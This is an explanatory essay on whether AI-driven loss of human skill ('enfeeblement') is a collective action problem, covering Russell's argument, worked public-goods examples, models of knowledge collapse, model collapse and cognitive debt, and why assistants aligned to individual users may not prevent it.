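# Human enfeeblement as a collective action problem, and whether AI aligned to each user can solve it

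## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Human enfeeblement is the loss of human skill and self-reliance that comes from handing tasks to machines. Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for a future in which people are alive and perhaps comfortable, but can no longer run, repair or judge the systems they depend on. This could happen without any machine turning against people, if they let software navigate, then translate, then draft, diagnose and program, each time for good reasons, until after a generation or two few of them could manage without it.

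Some of these writers regard enfeeblement as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each person add up to a result that nearly everyone would rather have avoided. Overfishing and carbon emissions are the usual examples of such problems. Enfeeblement puts at risk a society's shared competence, meaning the skill and knowledge its members hold between them. People benefit from this competence whether or not they helped to maintain it. Someone who cannot read an X-ray, for example, still benefits from living among people who can.

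The claim comes apart into three pieces, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

1. Offloading, which means letting AI do a task that a person would otherwise do and so practise, can be rational for each person who does it.
2. If enough people offload, the shared stock of competence can decay, and this can leave everyone worse off, including the people who offloaded.
3. Individually aligned AI, meaning an AI that faithfully serves the considered interests of the one user it works for, does not prevent this.

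Someone might agree that people will offload tasks to AI but doubt that anything valuable decays, since the AI may now supply what the lost skill used to. Others might agree that something valuable decays but expect a loyal assistant to warn its user in time.

### Where the idea comes from

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the plainest statement of the idea. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, makes the argument at the end of his last chapter, after supposing that people can build machines that stay under control. He starts from an estimate that more than a hundred billion people have lived and have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because until now a civilisation could continue only if each generation learned what the last one knew. Knowledge on paper has no effect until somebody reads it. Machines that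 can act on stored knowledge remove the need for people to learn it, and with it the practical reason for years of study.

Russell calls the mechanism "a tragedy of the commons". It may seem pointless for any one person to spend years acquiring skills that machines already have, but if everyone reasons that way, the human race loses its autonomy. He adds that well-designed machines may insist that people keep responsibility for themselves, but "myopic, lazy humans may disagree". He doubts that a technical remedy exists and proposes a cultural movement towards autonomy and ability.

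All three pieces appear within about a page, but the wording is loose in two places. Economists use "commons" for a resource that use depletes, such as a pasture, whereas knowledge does not wear out with use. The stock of knowledge shrinks because too few people add to it. "Myopic" describes people who harm themselves by being short-sighted, which is a different problem from a commons, since even perfectly far-sighted people would ruin one.

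Much of the later writing warns of enfeeblement without describing the mechanism behind it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists human enfeeblement as a separate type of risk, in which people become physically or mentally weaker because of AI's help and then mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. As a safeguard, it proposes agreed metrics for attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, so that a decline would be noticed. These metrics would not give anyone a reason to stop causing the decline.

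Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define enfeeblement as an erosion of know-how that comes from delegating more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself. In their account, speed drives the process. Organisations cede control to AI to keep up, displaced workers find it hard to return, and people have few incentives to learn. The account does not depend on whether one person's skill benefits her neighbours.

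*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, is unusual because it discusses both collective action problems and enfeeblement but doesn't connect them. It defines collective action problems, using emissions as an example, and applies the definition to armies that automate their weapons and companies that race each other. A few pages later, it describes enfeeblement as a "gradual slide into dependence" that begins with convenience. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has a chapter on collective action problems, which the introduction presents as a guide to competitive pressure between AI developers, militaries and AI systems.

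*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need humans to work, pay taxes and fight, and that this need fades as machines take over those roles. It concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". The paper also describes what it calls anticipatory disinvestment: once a task looks ready to be automated, firms and individuals invest less in the human ability to do it, which makes automation both more likely and more necessary.

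This is close to Russell's argument, but Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear a loss of influence, driven mainly by competition, in which people who hold back give way to people who do not. In their account, a worker offloads tasks to AI because she would otherwise lose her place. In Russell's, she does so because the skill is no longer worth the effort, even if she has no rivals. An agreement among competitors to hold back would therefore help her only in the first case.

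Some later texts move back towards Russell's view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes enfeeblement to "the accumulation of individually rational choices", but the harm it describes, that each delegation makes independent action a little harder, falls largely on the person who delegates. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the harm falls on everyone, as a collective action argument requires. Individual decisions to delegate could be reasonable and still together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The argument is more about institutions than skills, and it reserves the word "existential" for a permanent loss of the means of revision.

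The ambiguity also appears in how risks are classified. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts risks into domains, lists people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under human-computer interaction, close to overreliance, and puts competitive dynamics under a different heading.

### What other people get from one person's skill

Russell's argument requires that one person's learning matter to other people in ways they do not pay for, though he does not say so. Suppose a structural engineer can size a beam without software, and clients pay her for beam designs. If AI produces sound designs for less, she loses that income, which is hard on her but not in itself a loss to society.

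Her skill also let her step in if the software failed or its supplier withdrew it, and notice implausible answers in her colleagues' work as well as her own. Juniors learned the trade by working beside her. Occasionally she found a case that the textbooks had wrong and wrote it up, so that engineers she would never meet, and the next AI model, could learn from it.

She can charge for some of this, since universities pay teachers and firms pay auditors. The rest is an externality, an effect of someone's choice on others that the person doesn't take into account. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations, where the savings from replacing people with AI appear immediately, while "capability debt" builds up in the people who maintain the systems and society eventually becomes less able to train anyone. A firm that stops hiring juniors keeps all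 the savings but bears only a small part of the later shortage of seniors.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) adds something less tangible, the capacities people use to find out what matters to them, commit to it and coordinate around it. If offloading weakens these capacities, it also weakens people's ability to agree to stop offloading.

Economists would call the unpaid part of the engineer's contribution a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it and that one person's benefit leaves no less for others. According to Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), a society should want more of such a good as long as the additional benefits to everyone, added together, exceed the additional cost.

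An individual deciding for herself weighs everything she gives up by contributing against only her own share of the benefit. She may well do best by free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are especially prone to this because each member receives so little of the benefit from her own contribution, and that they usually need compulsion or private rewards for contributors to overcome it.

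When everybody free-rides, the result can be an equilibrium, a situation in which no one gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

### Harm to oneself

A person can also give up a skill that she will want in ten years. That is a mistake about her own interests, and a good assistant could prevent it. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell argued that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces.

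This answer works for the child, who will be glad of the skill later, but not for the engineer, whose skill will never again benefit her enough to justify the effort of maintaining it. That remains true however long she lives and however clearly she understands her situation. An assistant that refused to help her in order to benefit other people would no longer be serving only her.

### A society of 1,000 people

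An invented example with 1,000 people and one skill shows the difference in numbers. Keeping the skill takes time and effort valued at 10 over a lifetime, and returns 12 to its holder in income and usefulness. Each person who maintains the skill, called a keeper, also gives everyone in the society, herself included, a benefit of 0.05 through the unpaid contributions just described. Because 1,000 people receive that benefit, each keeper's contributions total 50 across the society.

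Before AI, self-interest is enough to maintain the public good. If everyone keeps the skill, each person ends up with 12 − 10 + (1,000 × 0.05) = 52. Someone who drops it saves the 10 but loses the 12 and her own 0.05, and ends up with 49.95. So nobody drops it, even if nobody cares about the common benefit. Russell similarly suggested to 80,000 Hours that societies reward learning with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because learning has been functional, and that without the function all that might "decay very rapidly".

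Now AI supplies 8 of the 12 to keepers and non-keepers alike. A keeper still has 12 in all, of which only 4 now depends on her skill. If *k* people keep the skill,

- a keeper ends up with 12 − 10 + 0.05*k*, or 2 + 0.05*k*;
- a non-keeper ends up with 8 + 0.05*k*.

If all 1,000 people keep the skill, each still has 52. But someone who drops it alone now gets 8 + (999 × 0.05) = 57.95, a gain of 5.95. The gain is the same however many others keep the skill, so everyone drops it and ends up with 8.

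The AI in this example never fails, deceives anyone or gives bad advice. It offered each person 8 for nothing, but once everyone had dropped the skill, each was 44 worse off. Early on, people who dropped the skill would not have seen a decline, because each would have had at least the original 52 as long as 880 or more people kept it. Nobody was short-sighted, either, because the 10 and the 12 cover a lifetime. Suppose that before AI someone had misjudged the 12 as 9. She would have dropped the skill and lost 2.05, and a good assistant could have corrected her. After AI, dropping the skill is no longer an error, and an honest assistant that considered only her interests would have to advise it.

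The result would hold even if the 8 were far smaller. Any value above 2.05 gives each person a reason to drop the skill, because their net gain from keeping it was so small. A mediocre AI could lead everyone to drop the skill and leave each person with little more than 2.

The 0.05 matters much more. It represents what keepers contribute that AI does not replace. By Samuelson's rule a keeper is worth having, since she yields 4 to herself and 50 across the society for a cost of 10. But if AI also took over most of the checking, teaching and discovery, so that a keeper's contribution to the society fell from 50 to less than 6, the cost of her skill would exceed its total benefit. Dropping the skill would then be the right choice for the society, and there would be no collective action problem. This is a possible objection to treating enfeeblement as a collective action problem, and whether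 it holds probably differs from skill to skill.

The example also illustrates Olson's argument about group size. If the benefit of 50 from one person keeping the skill were shared among a crew of eight instead of 1,000 people, her own share would be 6.25. Adding her private benefit of 4 gives 10.25, which exceeds the cost of 10, so all eight would keep the skill without any agreement. In a crew of nine, the total would be about 9.56, so they would not. The example covers a single point in time. Dynamic models, in which knowledge builds up and decays over the years, can also show how fast the skill is lost and whether the loss reverses.

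### When fifty keepers are enough

A steady 0.05 per keeper holds only if every keeper counts the same. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine. Sometimes the contributions add up, as they do above. Sometimes the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when a sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch. In other cases only the best effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

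A reserve of skill against the failure of AI seems to fall somewhere in between. A town may need a few dozen people who can run the waterworks by hand, and gain nothing from the next hundred. Suppose that 50 or more keepers give everyone a benefit of 50, and that fewer give no benefit. (Hirshleifer calls the case where one keeper is enough "best shot" and the case where all 1,000 are needed "weakest link".) The other numbers stay the same. With at least 50 keepers, a keeper gets 2 + 50 = 52 and a non-keeper gets 8 + 50 = 58. With fewer, they get 2 and 8.

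| Number of keepers | Each adds 0.05: keeper | Each adds 0.05: non-keeper | Threshold of 50: keeper | Threshold of 50: non-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | – | 52 | – |
| 999 | 51.95 | 57.95 | 52 | 58 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 10.50 | 52 | 58 |
| 49 | 4.45 | 10.45 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | – | 8 | – | 8 |

The threshold version has two equilibria. In one, nobody keeps the skill and everyone has 8; anyone who kept it alone would have 2. In the other, exactly 50 people keep it. A keeper who quit would leave only 49 and drop from 52 to 8, and a non-keeper who joined would drop from 58 to 52, so neither has reason to change. With any other number of keepers, each of them would gain 6 by quitting.

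Fifty keepers and 950 non-keepers have a total of 57,700, more than the 52,000 they would have if everyone kept the skill, so mass offloading is no longer a problem. The remaining problem is who will volunteer to keep the skill, because each person would rather be one of the 950 and nothing in the situation determines who the 50 will be.

Goodwill and guesswork are not enough to get fifty people to keep the skill. A person gains 44 by keeping it if exactly 49 others do, and loses 6 otherwise, so she should volunteer only if she puts the chance that exactly 49 others will above 12 percent. If the other 999 people decide independently, each with the same probability of volunteering, that chance never rises above 6 percent. The fifty therefore have to know who they are and be able to rely on one another. Making up the 6 that each of them forgoes would take 300 in all, or 0.30 from each of the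 1,000 people, provided that someone can collect it.

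## Mathematical models of shared knowledge shrinking while each user gains

In the example of 1,000 people, everyone gives up the skill at the same time and the loss is immediate. Shared knowledge would more likely decline over years, so the people who stop adding to it may not be the people who are harmed by its loss. Three papers from 2026 model such a process. In each, using AI benefits the individual user but can leave the group worse off. Public knowledge decays in one paper, the AI itself in another, and people's own ability to reason in the third.

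### Knowledge that goes out of date

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give the fullest account in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision combines general knowledge, which holds for everybody, with context-specific knowledge about the case. For example, a doctor has to understand both how a disease works and what is happening in a particular patient. Observing the patient closely is of little use without an understanding of the disease.

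In the model, each person guesses two numbers in each period. One number is the same for everyone and stands for general knowledge. The other differs from person to person and stands for individual circumstances. A guess counts as right if it is within 1 of the true number. In the simplest version, a person earns 1 if both guesses are right and nothing otherwise.

People improve their guesses by making an effort to learn. The effort gives a person information about her own circumstances and, as a by-product, adds a little information about the common number to a public pool that people in later periods can draw on. In the paper's example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug. Most of her reward comes from repairing her own system. A clear public explanation of the bug would help many other developers but bring her very little.

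Let X be the accuracy of general knowledge and Y the accuracy of a person's knowledge of her own circumstances. (Accuracy here means one divided by the variance of the error, so at an accuracy of 4 the typical error is half as large as at 1.) Her payoff is

payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

where G is the probability that a guess is right. It is 68 percent at an accuracy of 1, 95 percent at 4 and 99.7 percent at 9. The last term is the cost of her effort *e*, and α, a number above 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. Y is the sum of what she knew already, what her effort adds (λ for each unit of effort) and what AI adds through personal advice.

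She goes on learning until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

G(X) × λ × g(Y) = e^(α−1)

Here g(Y) is how much a little more accuracy raises the probability of a right guess. It shrinks quickly as Y grows, so good advice from AI makes her own effort less worthwhile. More general knowledge has the opposite effect, because G(X) multiplies everything she learns about her own case. The condition omits her contribution to the public pool, because one person among very many can't change X noticeably and only later people would benefit. This omitted benefit is the externality, which was 0.05 per keeper in the example of 1,000 people.

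The pool changes from one period to the next according to

1/X next period = 1/(X + new knowledge) + drift

New knowledge is the sum of everyone's by-products. Drift represents changes in the world, such as new diseases or financial products, that make old knowledge less useful even if nobody forgets anything.

Suppose drift is 0.5 and X is 1. If people add 1 unit of new knowledge per period, next period's 1/X is 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so X stays at 1. If they add nothing, X falls to 0.67, then 0.5, then 0.4. Even small contributions eventually stop the decline. An inflow of 0.5 holds X at 0.78, and an inflow of 0.1 holds it at 0.4.

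### When the decline feeds itself

In this model, unlike in the example of 1,000 people, one person's decision to drop the skill changes what the skill is worth to her neighbours. When X falls, knowledge of one's own circumstances becomes less useful, so people make less effort, and X falls further.

Whether the spiral takes X all the way to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. In the model it equals 1/(α − 1). Suppose X is already small and then drops to a quarter of its level. At small X, the reward for effort varies with the square root of X, so it halves. The inflow needed to hold X steady varies with the square of X, so it falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than enough to hold X steady, so X recovers. With an elasticity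 of 6, they cut it to a sixty-fourth, and X keeps falling. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which effort also falls to a sixteenth.

Below 4, X returns to a single positive level from any starting point above zero. AI lowers this level but does not make X collapse to zero. Above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. Up to a threshold accuracy, X has two stable steady states (levels that persist from one period to the next), one high and one zero, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet at the threshold. Past the threshold, X falls to zero however much the society knew to begin with, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

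The high level meets the tipping point while both are still well above zero, so the long-run stock of shared knowledge falls abruptly when AI crosses the threshold, and a small improvement in AI could set off a large loss. After the collapse, the AI's personal advice is as accurate as before, but people no longer have the general knowledge they need to use it.

At an elasticity of 4, which is high, a 10 percent fall in the reward leads people to cut their effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort in medicine may be less elastic, because professional standards require every doctor to train for years whatever the reward. They also find that the threshold for collapse rises if people can learn about their own case while adding less to the pool. If contributions rise only with the square root of effort, even weak effort adds a fair amount, and zero shared knowledge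 becomes a trap only above an elasticity of 8.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, an appraisal of the paper, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) complain that popular summaries dropped these conditions and presented the end of human knowledge as a mathematical certainty. They expect physicians, lawyers and engineers to keep up their effort because liability, licensing and reputation depend on it, and they think the outcome depends above all on the elasticity.

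That is true of the trap at zero, but people can be worse off without it.

### Why more accurate AI can lower welfare

The table below applies the paper's equations to invented numbers. Drift is 0.5, the elasticity is 1, and without AI people add 1 unit of new knowledge per period. Before AI, each person's Y is 1, half of it from her own effort. Each row gives steady-state levels.

| Accuracy of AI advice | New knowledge per period | General knowledge (X) | Guess about the common number right | Guess about own circumstances right | Payoff after cost of effort |
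|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68% | 68% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 62% | 81% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 55% | 89% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 41% | 97% | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 21% | over 99% | 0.21 |

Moderately accurate AI helps, and the payoff peaks at just under 0.50 when accuracy is between 1 and 2. As accuracy rises further, the payoff falls below what people had without AI. Raising the accuracy of the advice from 4 to 8 can add only about 3 percentage points to a guess that is already right 97 percent of the time, but it halves the chance of getting the common number right. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on people's prior knowledge, that the best accuracy is finite whether the elasticity is above or below 4. When the elasticity is below 4, welfare approaches zero as AI accuracy grows without limit.

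The payoff rises before it falls. If an AI with an accuracy of 4 arrives in a society where X is 1, the first group of users gets a payoff of 0.66 instead of 0.42, because they have good advice as well as the knowledge earlier people built up. Each later group inherits less knowledge. The ninth is the first to do worse than people did before AI, and the payoff eventually settles at 0.39. No individual in any of the nine groups could have done better by changing only their own choice.

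Pooling knowledge more widely raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy, because more of the people who follow then learn from each person's effort. It also raises the threshold for collapse, but only logarithmically with the pool's size. With an elasticity of 5, making an already large pool ten times larger raises the threshold by roughly 0.9.

In the same limit, the best accuracy is 1/α of the threshold for collapse, and the paper emphasises the gap between the two. But an elasticity above 4 means an α below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 percent of the threshold. That is uncomfortably close for a regulator who wanted to cap AI accuracy, as the paper proposes, and had to estimate both numbers.

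### A model in which the AI gets worse

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train a model on the output of earlier models. The more people use AI, the more of its output ends up in the training data, and the worse the next model becomes.

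In their game, pairs of people produce something together, such as a report. Each person can do her share herself, hand it to AI or do nothing. Doing it herself costs her *c_h* and is worth *b*/2 to each partner. Handing it to AI costs her less, *c_a*, and is worth *a*/2 to each partner, where *a* is lower than *b* by *m* times the fraction of people using AI, and *m* is the strength of model collapse. People copy whoever is doing better until nobody gains by switching.

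The paper classifies tasks in two ways. A task is high-incentive if people would do it without AI, which requires *b* > 2*c_h*, so that a person's own half of the benefit covers her cost. Collapse is strong if it stops AI from taking over completely, which happens when *m* > min(*b*, 2*c_h*) − 2*c_a*. The table shows average payoffs calculated from the paper's formulas and parameters, with a human cost of 2 and an AI cost of 1.5.

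| | Weak collapse (*m* = 0.4) | Strong collapse (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| High incentive (*b* = 4.5): 2.5 without AI | Everyone uses AI: 2.6 | Half use AI, half do the work themselves: 2.25 |
| Low incentive (*b* = 3.5): 0 without AI | Everyone uses AI: 1.6 | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing: 0.38 |

In the paper's examples, automated transcription is a low-incentive task with weak collapse, and code documentation is a low-incentive task with strong collapse. AI-assisted diagnosis is a high-incentive task with weak collapse. Fiction, journalism and scientific research are high-incentive tasks with strong collapse, because their output returns to the training data.

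Their Theorem 1 states that AI always lowers welfare in this last group. With the numbers above, the first person to switch saves 0.5 in effort and loses almost nothing in quality, so her payoff rises from 2.5 to nearly 3. As others follow, AI's output gets worse, and once half the population has switched, switching no longer raises a person's payoff.

At that point, a share done by AI is worth 0.5 less to each partner than one done by a person. The user saves 0.5, which offsets her own loss, but her partner loses 0.5 and saves nothing. Each user therefore causes a net loss of 0.5, and with half the population using AI, the average payoff falls by 0.25. The proof requires only that AI quality declines with use, not necessarily linearly, and that the population settles at such a mixture.

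Before that point, everyone seems to gain for a while. The average payoff rises until an eighth of people use AI, and falls below its original level once more than a quarter do. Stronger collapse does not always cause a larger loss. At *m* = 1 everyone uses AI and the average payoff is only 2.0, whereas at *m* = 2 the poor quality drives half of them back to doing the work themselves.

Habit can increase the loss from AI. One extension of the model assumes that people must use the same method for routine and creative work. With the paper's parameters, the loss from AI is 0.12 when nobody has any routine work and 0.75 when routine work takes up 56 percent of people's time, because AI's usefulness for routine work leads them to use it for creative work too.

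The game does not show enfeeblement, because a person who has used AI for years can go back to doing the work herself at the old cost and quality. If developers could keep AI output out of their training data, *m* would fall to zero and AI would raise the average payoff by 0.5. A provider, meaning a company that runs an AI model for many users, also has a commercial reason to keep it out, since its own product is getting worse, whereas nobody owns the public pool in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

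Baumann and colleagues also suggest that a lasting mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm in practice. This inference assumes that the work takes everyone the same effort. If some people write more easily than others, a mixture may only mean that the people who find writing easy still do it themselves.

### The ability to check AI as a public good

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary paper, models a decline in human ability itself. Each person has a stock of cognitive capital, her ability to reason and check things without help. This stock shrinks over time and grows when she works unaided or practises deliberately. The more of her work she gives to AI, the less she adds to the stock. She also accumulates "cognitive debt", the amount of work she has produced with AI and could not reproduce or correct herself. The debt doesn't reduce her output until the AI fails or a task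 goes beyond what it can do, and then her output falls in proportion to the debt.

The paper adds a society's capacity to verify what AI produces to the argument about shared competence. This capacity depends on everyone's combined cognitive capital, and in a crisis, losses begin when the exposed debt exceeds it. Meng treats the capacity as a public good and concludes that people use AI more than is best for the group, because each person considers only what her own ability will be worth to her.

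Meng attributes part of the overuse of AI to other causes. In the model, people lower their estimate of the risk of AI failure after every period without one, even though the true risk is rising as their abilities decline. They also compete for output. An assistant that corrected their risk estimates would reduce the overuse but leave the public good undersupplied.

But the public-good part is the least worked out. Meng's proof assumes that a unit of ability is worth more to society than to its owner, without deriving how much more, and the equation for what a planner should maximise does not include verification capacity. The model also treats ability as a single quantity, although someone may lose skill at translating but keep skill at diagnosing.

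People in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues live for only one period, so they might overuse AI only because they won't need their skills later. Meng's model helps address this doubt, because its people have a future and value their later skills, yet still overuse AI.

### People who go on learning anyway

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, an essay written soon after the knowledge-collapse paper, Hollis Robbins objects to the paper's assumption that people are all alike. Every group in the model is identical, makes one choice and disappears, so generations never overlap and nobody's main job is producing general knowledge.

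Robbins draws on anthropologists who explain long human lives partly by the work of grandmothers, who provide for dependents after they can no longer have children. She argues that older experts play a similar role in sustaining knowledge. They teach and correct others because they care about their apprentices and reputations, so AI that gives good personal advice does not remove their reason to do so. Acemoglu and colleagues make a related point about medical training standards, but they treat these standards as making effort less elastic rather than introducing a separate kind of person.

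These experts add an inflow to the equation for X that does not fall when everyone else stops learning, so zero is no longer a steady state. Even a small inflow can have a large effect. In the illustration above, suppose that AI advice becomes perfect and everyone else stops learning. An inflow of about 0.06 would keep X at 0.31, and people would be as well off as they were before AI. Fifty-nine people out of 1,000 would supply that inflow if they kept learning as hard as everyone once did, leaving aside the cost of supporting them. This number is close to the fifty keepers in the threshold example, but for a different reason.

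So the objection succeeds against the prediction of total collapse, but the stock X still falls from 1 to 0.31 in the illustration. The objection also leaves open where new experts will come from. Many of today's experts learned because the skill paid. If AI removes that reward for novices, existing experts can maintain the stock until they retire, but then someone has to pay for their replacements.

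### If AI makes the discoveries

In the main model of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI gives personal advice but never discovers anything general. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the weakest assumption, citing AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures added to what all biologists know. They add a term for AI's own contribution to the stock of shared knowledge. If that contribution is large enough to make up for the lost human effort, the stock no longer has to decline as AI improves, and it may grow.

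AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a clinician write up a difficult case for publication. If AI handles routine problems, people might turn to harder ones whose solutions teach others more. The model cannot represent this shift because it has only one kind of effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this in an extension where AI pools knowledge more widely as it becomes more accurate. The stock of shared knowledge still shrinks towards zero unless pooling grows fast enough. With the elasticity of 1 used in the table, pooling would have to grow by about 65 percent for each additional unit of accuracy.

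Another extension adds synthetic data, meaning knowledge that AI generates without human effort. The lowest steady state is then above zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers every steady state examined. That decline assumes that the inflow of synthetic data stays constant while the advice improves. If the same progress in AI raises both, as seems likely in at least some fields, the extension does not determine whether the stock of shared knowledge rises or falls.

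How much synthetic data helps probably depends on how easily someone can check a result. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to help most where a rule or a program can confirm an answer, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. They expect it to help much less where checking is slow or expensive, and a model that learns from its own output in those areas may get worse.

Mathematics is therefore the hardest case for their argument. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can verify a machine's theorem before any mathematician has read it, so new theorems need not depend on human effort. In the illustration, an AI that supplied 1 unit of new knowledge per period would hold X at 1 with nobody learning. With perfect personal advice as well, people would get 0.68 instead of 0.42, and by the model's own measure of welfare no problem would remain.

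The model still leaves out the skill needed to read and understand shared knowledge, because it lets everyone draw on the pool without effort. A library of correct proofs that nobody could follow would count fully as general knowledge. Yet someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask, and whether the result applies to the bridge or the drug they are working on. A supply of theorems does not by itself produce people who can make these judgments.

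If those judgments still matter, the loss is in people's ability to check and apply knowledge, which is closer to Meng's public good than to the stock X. If AI can make those judgments reliably too, the case for a collective loss depends on what people value in their own competence, or on the risk that the AI becomes unavailable.

### What nobody has estimated

None of the three papers fits its model to data. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", Baumann and colleagues chose their parameters to illustrate each type of task, and Meng's curves come from simulations. Falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia is consistent with people contributing less public knowledge, but it does not show how much general knowledge people have lost or whether they now share knowledge elsewhere.

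Kallel and El Louadi propose to estimate the elasticity of effort from the staggered introduction of AI tools across firms or regions. But they define it as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the dividing line of 4 concerns the response of effort to its reward. They acknowledge that such a study would measure changes in visible public contributions, not the underlying parameter. The elasticity will also differ between occupations, so an average could hide a few fields where people have stopped learning.

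They also suggest testing whether AI recommendations get worse in fields where people rely on them heavily. That would be a good test of the game by Baumann and colleagues, but it would not tell us much about knowledge collapse, because in that model the accuracy of the advice stays fixed while people's decisions get worse.

Kallel and El Louadi also point to similar fears about earlier technologies, beginning with Socrates on writing. Most of those technologies ended up extending what people knew. They take this as a reason to be less confident in any new alarm, but accept that AI differs from writing and printing because it can replace reasoning itself, not only the storage of its results. They also object that the division into general and context-specific knowledge is fixed, so the model includes the skills that AI erodes but leaves out new ones, such as framing a problem for a machine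 and judging its answer.

The models also don't specify how long a period lasts, which could be a year or a working lifetime, and nobody has measured drift in any field. If drift is 0.5, a knowledge stock of 1 halves in two periods when nobody adds to it. If drift is 0.05, which may fit a subject such as anatomy better than programming, the same loss takes twenty periods.

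## Why an assistant loyal to one user may leave the problem in place

In the models of shrinking knowledge, people decide for themselves how much to hand over to AI. An adviser that knows its user well, never flatters her and works only for her considered interests doesn't change the equilibria, though it might help her decide better. The reason can be given as a short proof.

### The proof

Suppose each person chooses an option, such as keeping a skill or dropping it, and her payoff depends on everyone's choices. Her best response is the option with the highest payoff for her, given what the others choose. In an equilibrium, everyone is playing a best response.

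1. An individually aligned assistant ranks outcomes as its user would on reflection, so it maximises her payoff.
2. It works for her alone, so it takes other people's choices as given.
3. It therefore recommends a best response for her.
4. So any set of choices that is an equilibrium without assistants is also one with them, and no new equilibria appear.

In the example of 1,000 people, each person's loyal assistant would recommend dropping the skill, and everyone would end up with 8 instead of 52.

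In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model people who each hand a decision to their own AI agent. They prove that even if every agent shares its user's preferences perfectly and never makes a mistake, the only equilibrium can fall short of the best joint outcome by almost the whole range between the best and the worst that people could get. In the example of 1,000 people, a person does best as the only one to drop the skill (57.95) and worst as the only one to keep it (2.05). The equilibrium is 44 below the best joint outcome, or 79 percent of that range.

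A more capable assistant makes dropping the skill more attractive. If AI supplied 11 instead of 8, the gain from dropping would rise from 5.95 to 8.95. Everyone would then end up with 11, which is better than 8 but still 41 short of 52.

A more faithful assistant can also do harm by correcting mistakes that happened to help other people. Suppose that 300 people keep the skill out of habit, or because they overrate what it earns them. Each of them has 17, and the other 700 people each have 23. If an assistant points out the mistake, any one of the 300 can gain 5.95 by giving up the skill. But if all 300 do so, everyone ends up with 8.

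The proof shows which outcomes are equilibria, but not which one people reach when there are several. This matters for the version of the example in which fifty keepers are enough. The proof also assumes that assistants only choose among the options their users already had. Agents that could make binding deals with one another would add new options, and Sourbut and colleagues treat this ability to cooperate as a separate requirement from alignment. *Institutional AI* (2026) responds to the same gap between equilibrium and best joint outcome by arguing instead for institutions that change the payoffs.

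### Direct and social alignment

Several earlier texts reach the same conclusion without a proof. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever that does to anyone else, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. The difference is externalities, because a directly aligned system counts effects on other people only as far as its operator cares about them. The two kinds of alignment would coincide if the operator were perfectly altruistic.

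In one example, a developer trains a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it increases political polarisation and carries on. The model does what he wants. The harm from enfeeblement is less obvious. An assistant that gives an engineer a sound beam design harms nobody with the design itself, but other people lose out because she no longer checks work, teaches or publishes.

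Korinek and Balwit also distinguish between operators who break existing norms and new effects that no norm covers yet. Enfeeblement is one of the new effects. In their example, when surveillance took a lot of labour, governments watched only a few important targets, so legal limits on mass surveillance would have been unnecessary. Similarly, nobody needed a rule telling engineers to stay competent as long as competence was rewarded.

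The paper defines its terms, but it does not derive what happens when many directly aligned systems interact. Its "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which for a chat assistant is mostly the provider. An assistant could therefore be directly aligned in this sense without being loyal to its user.

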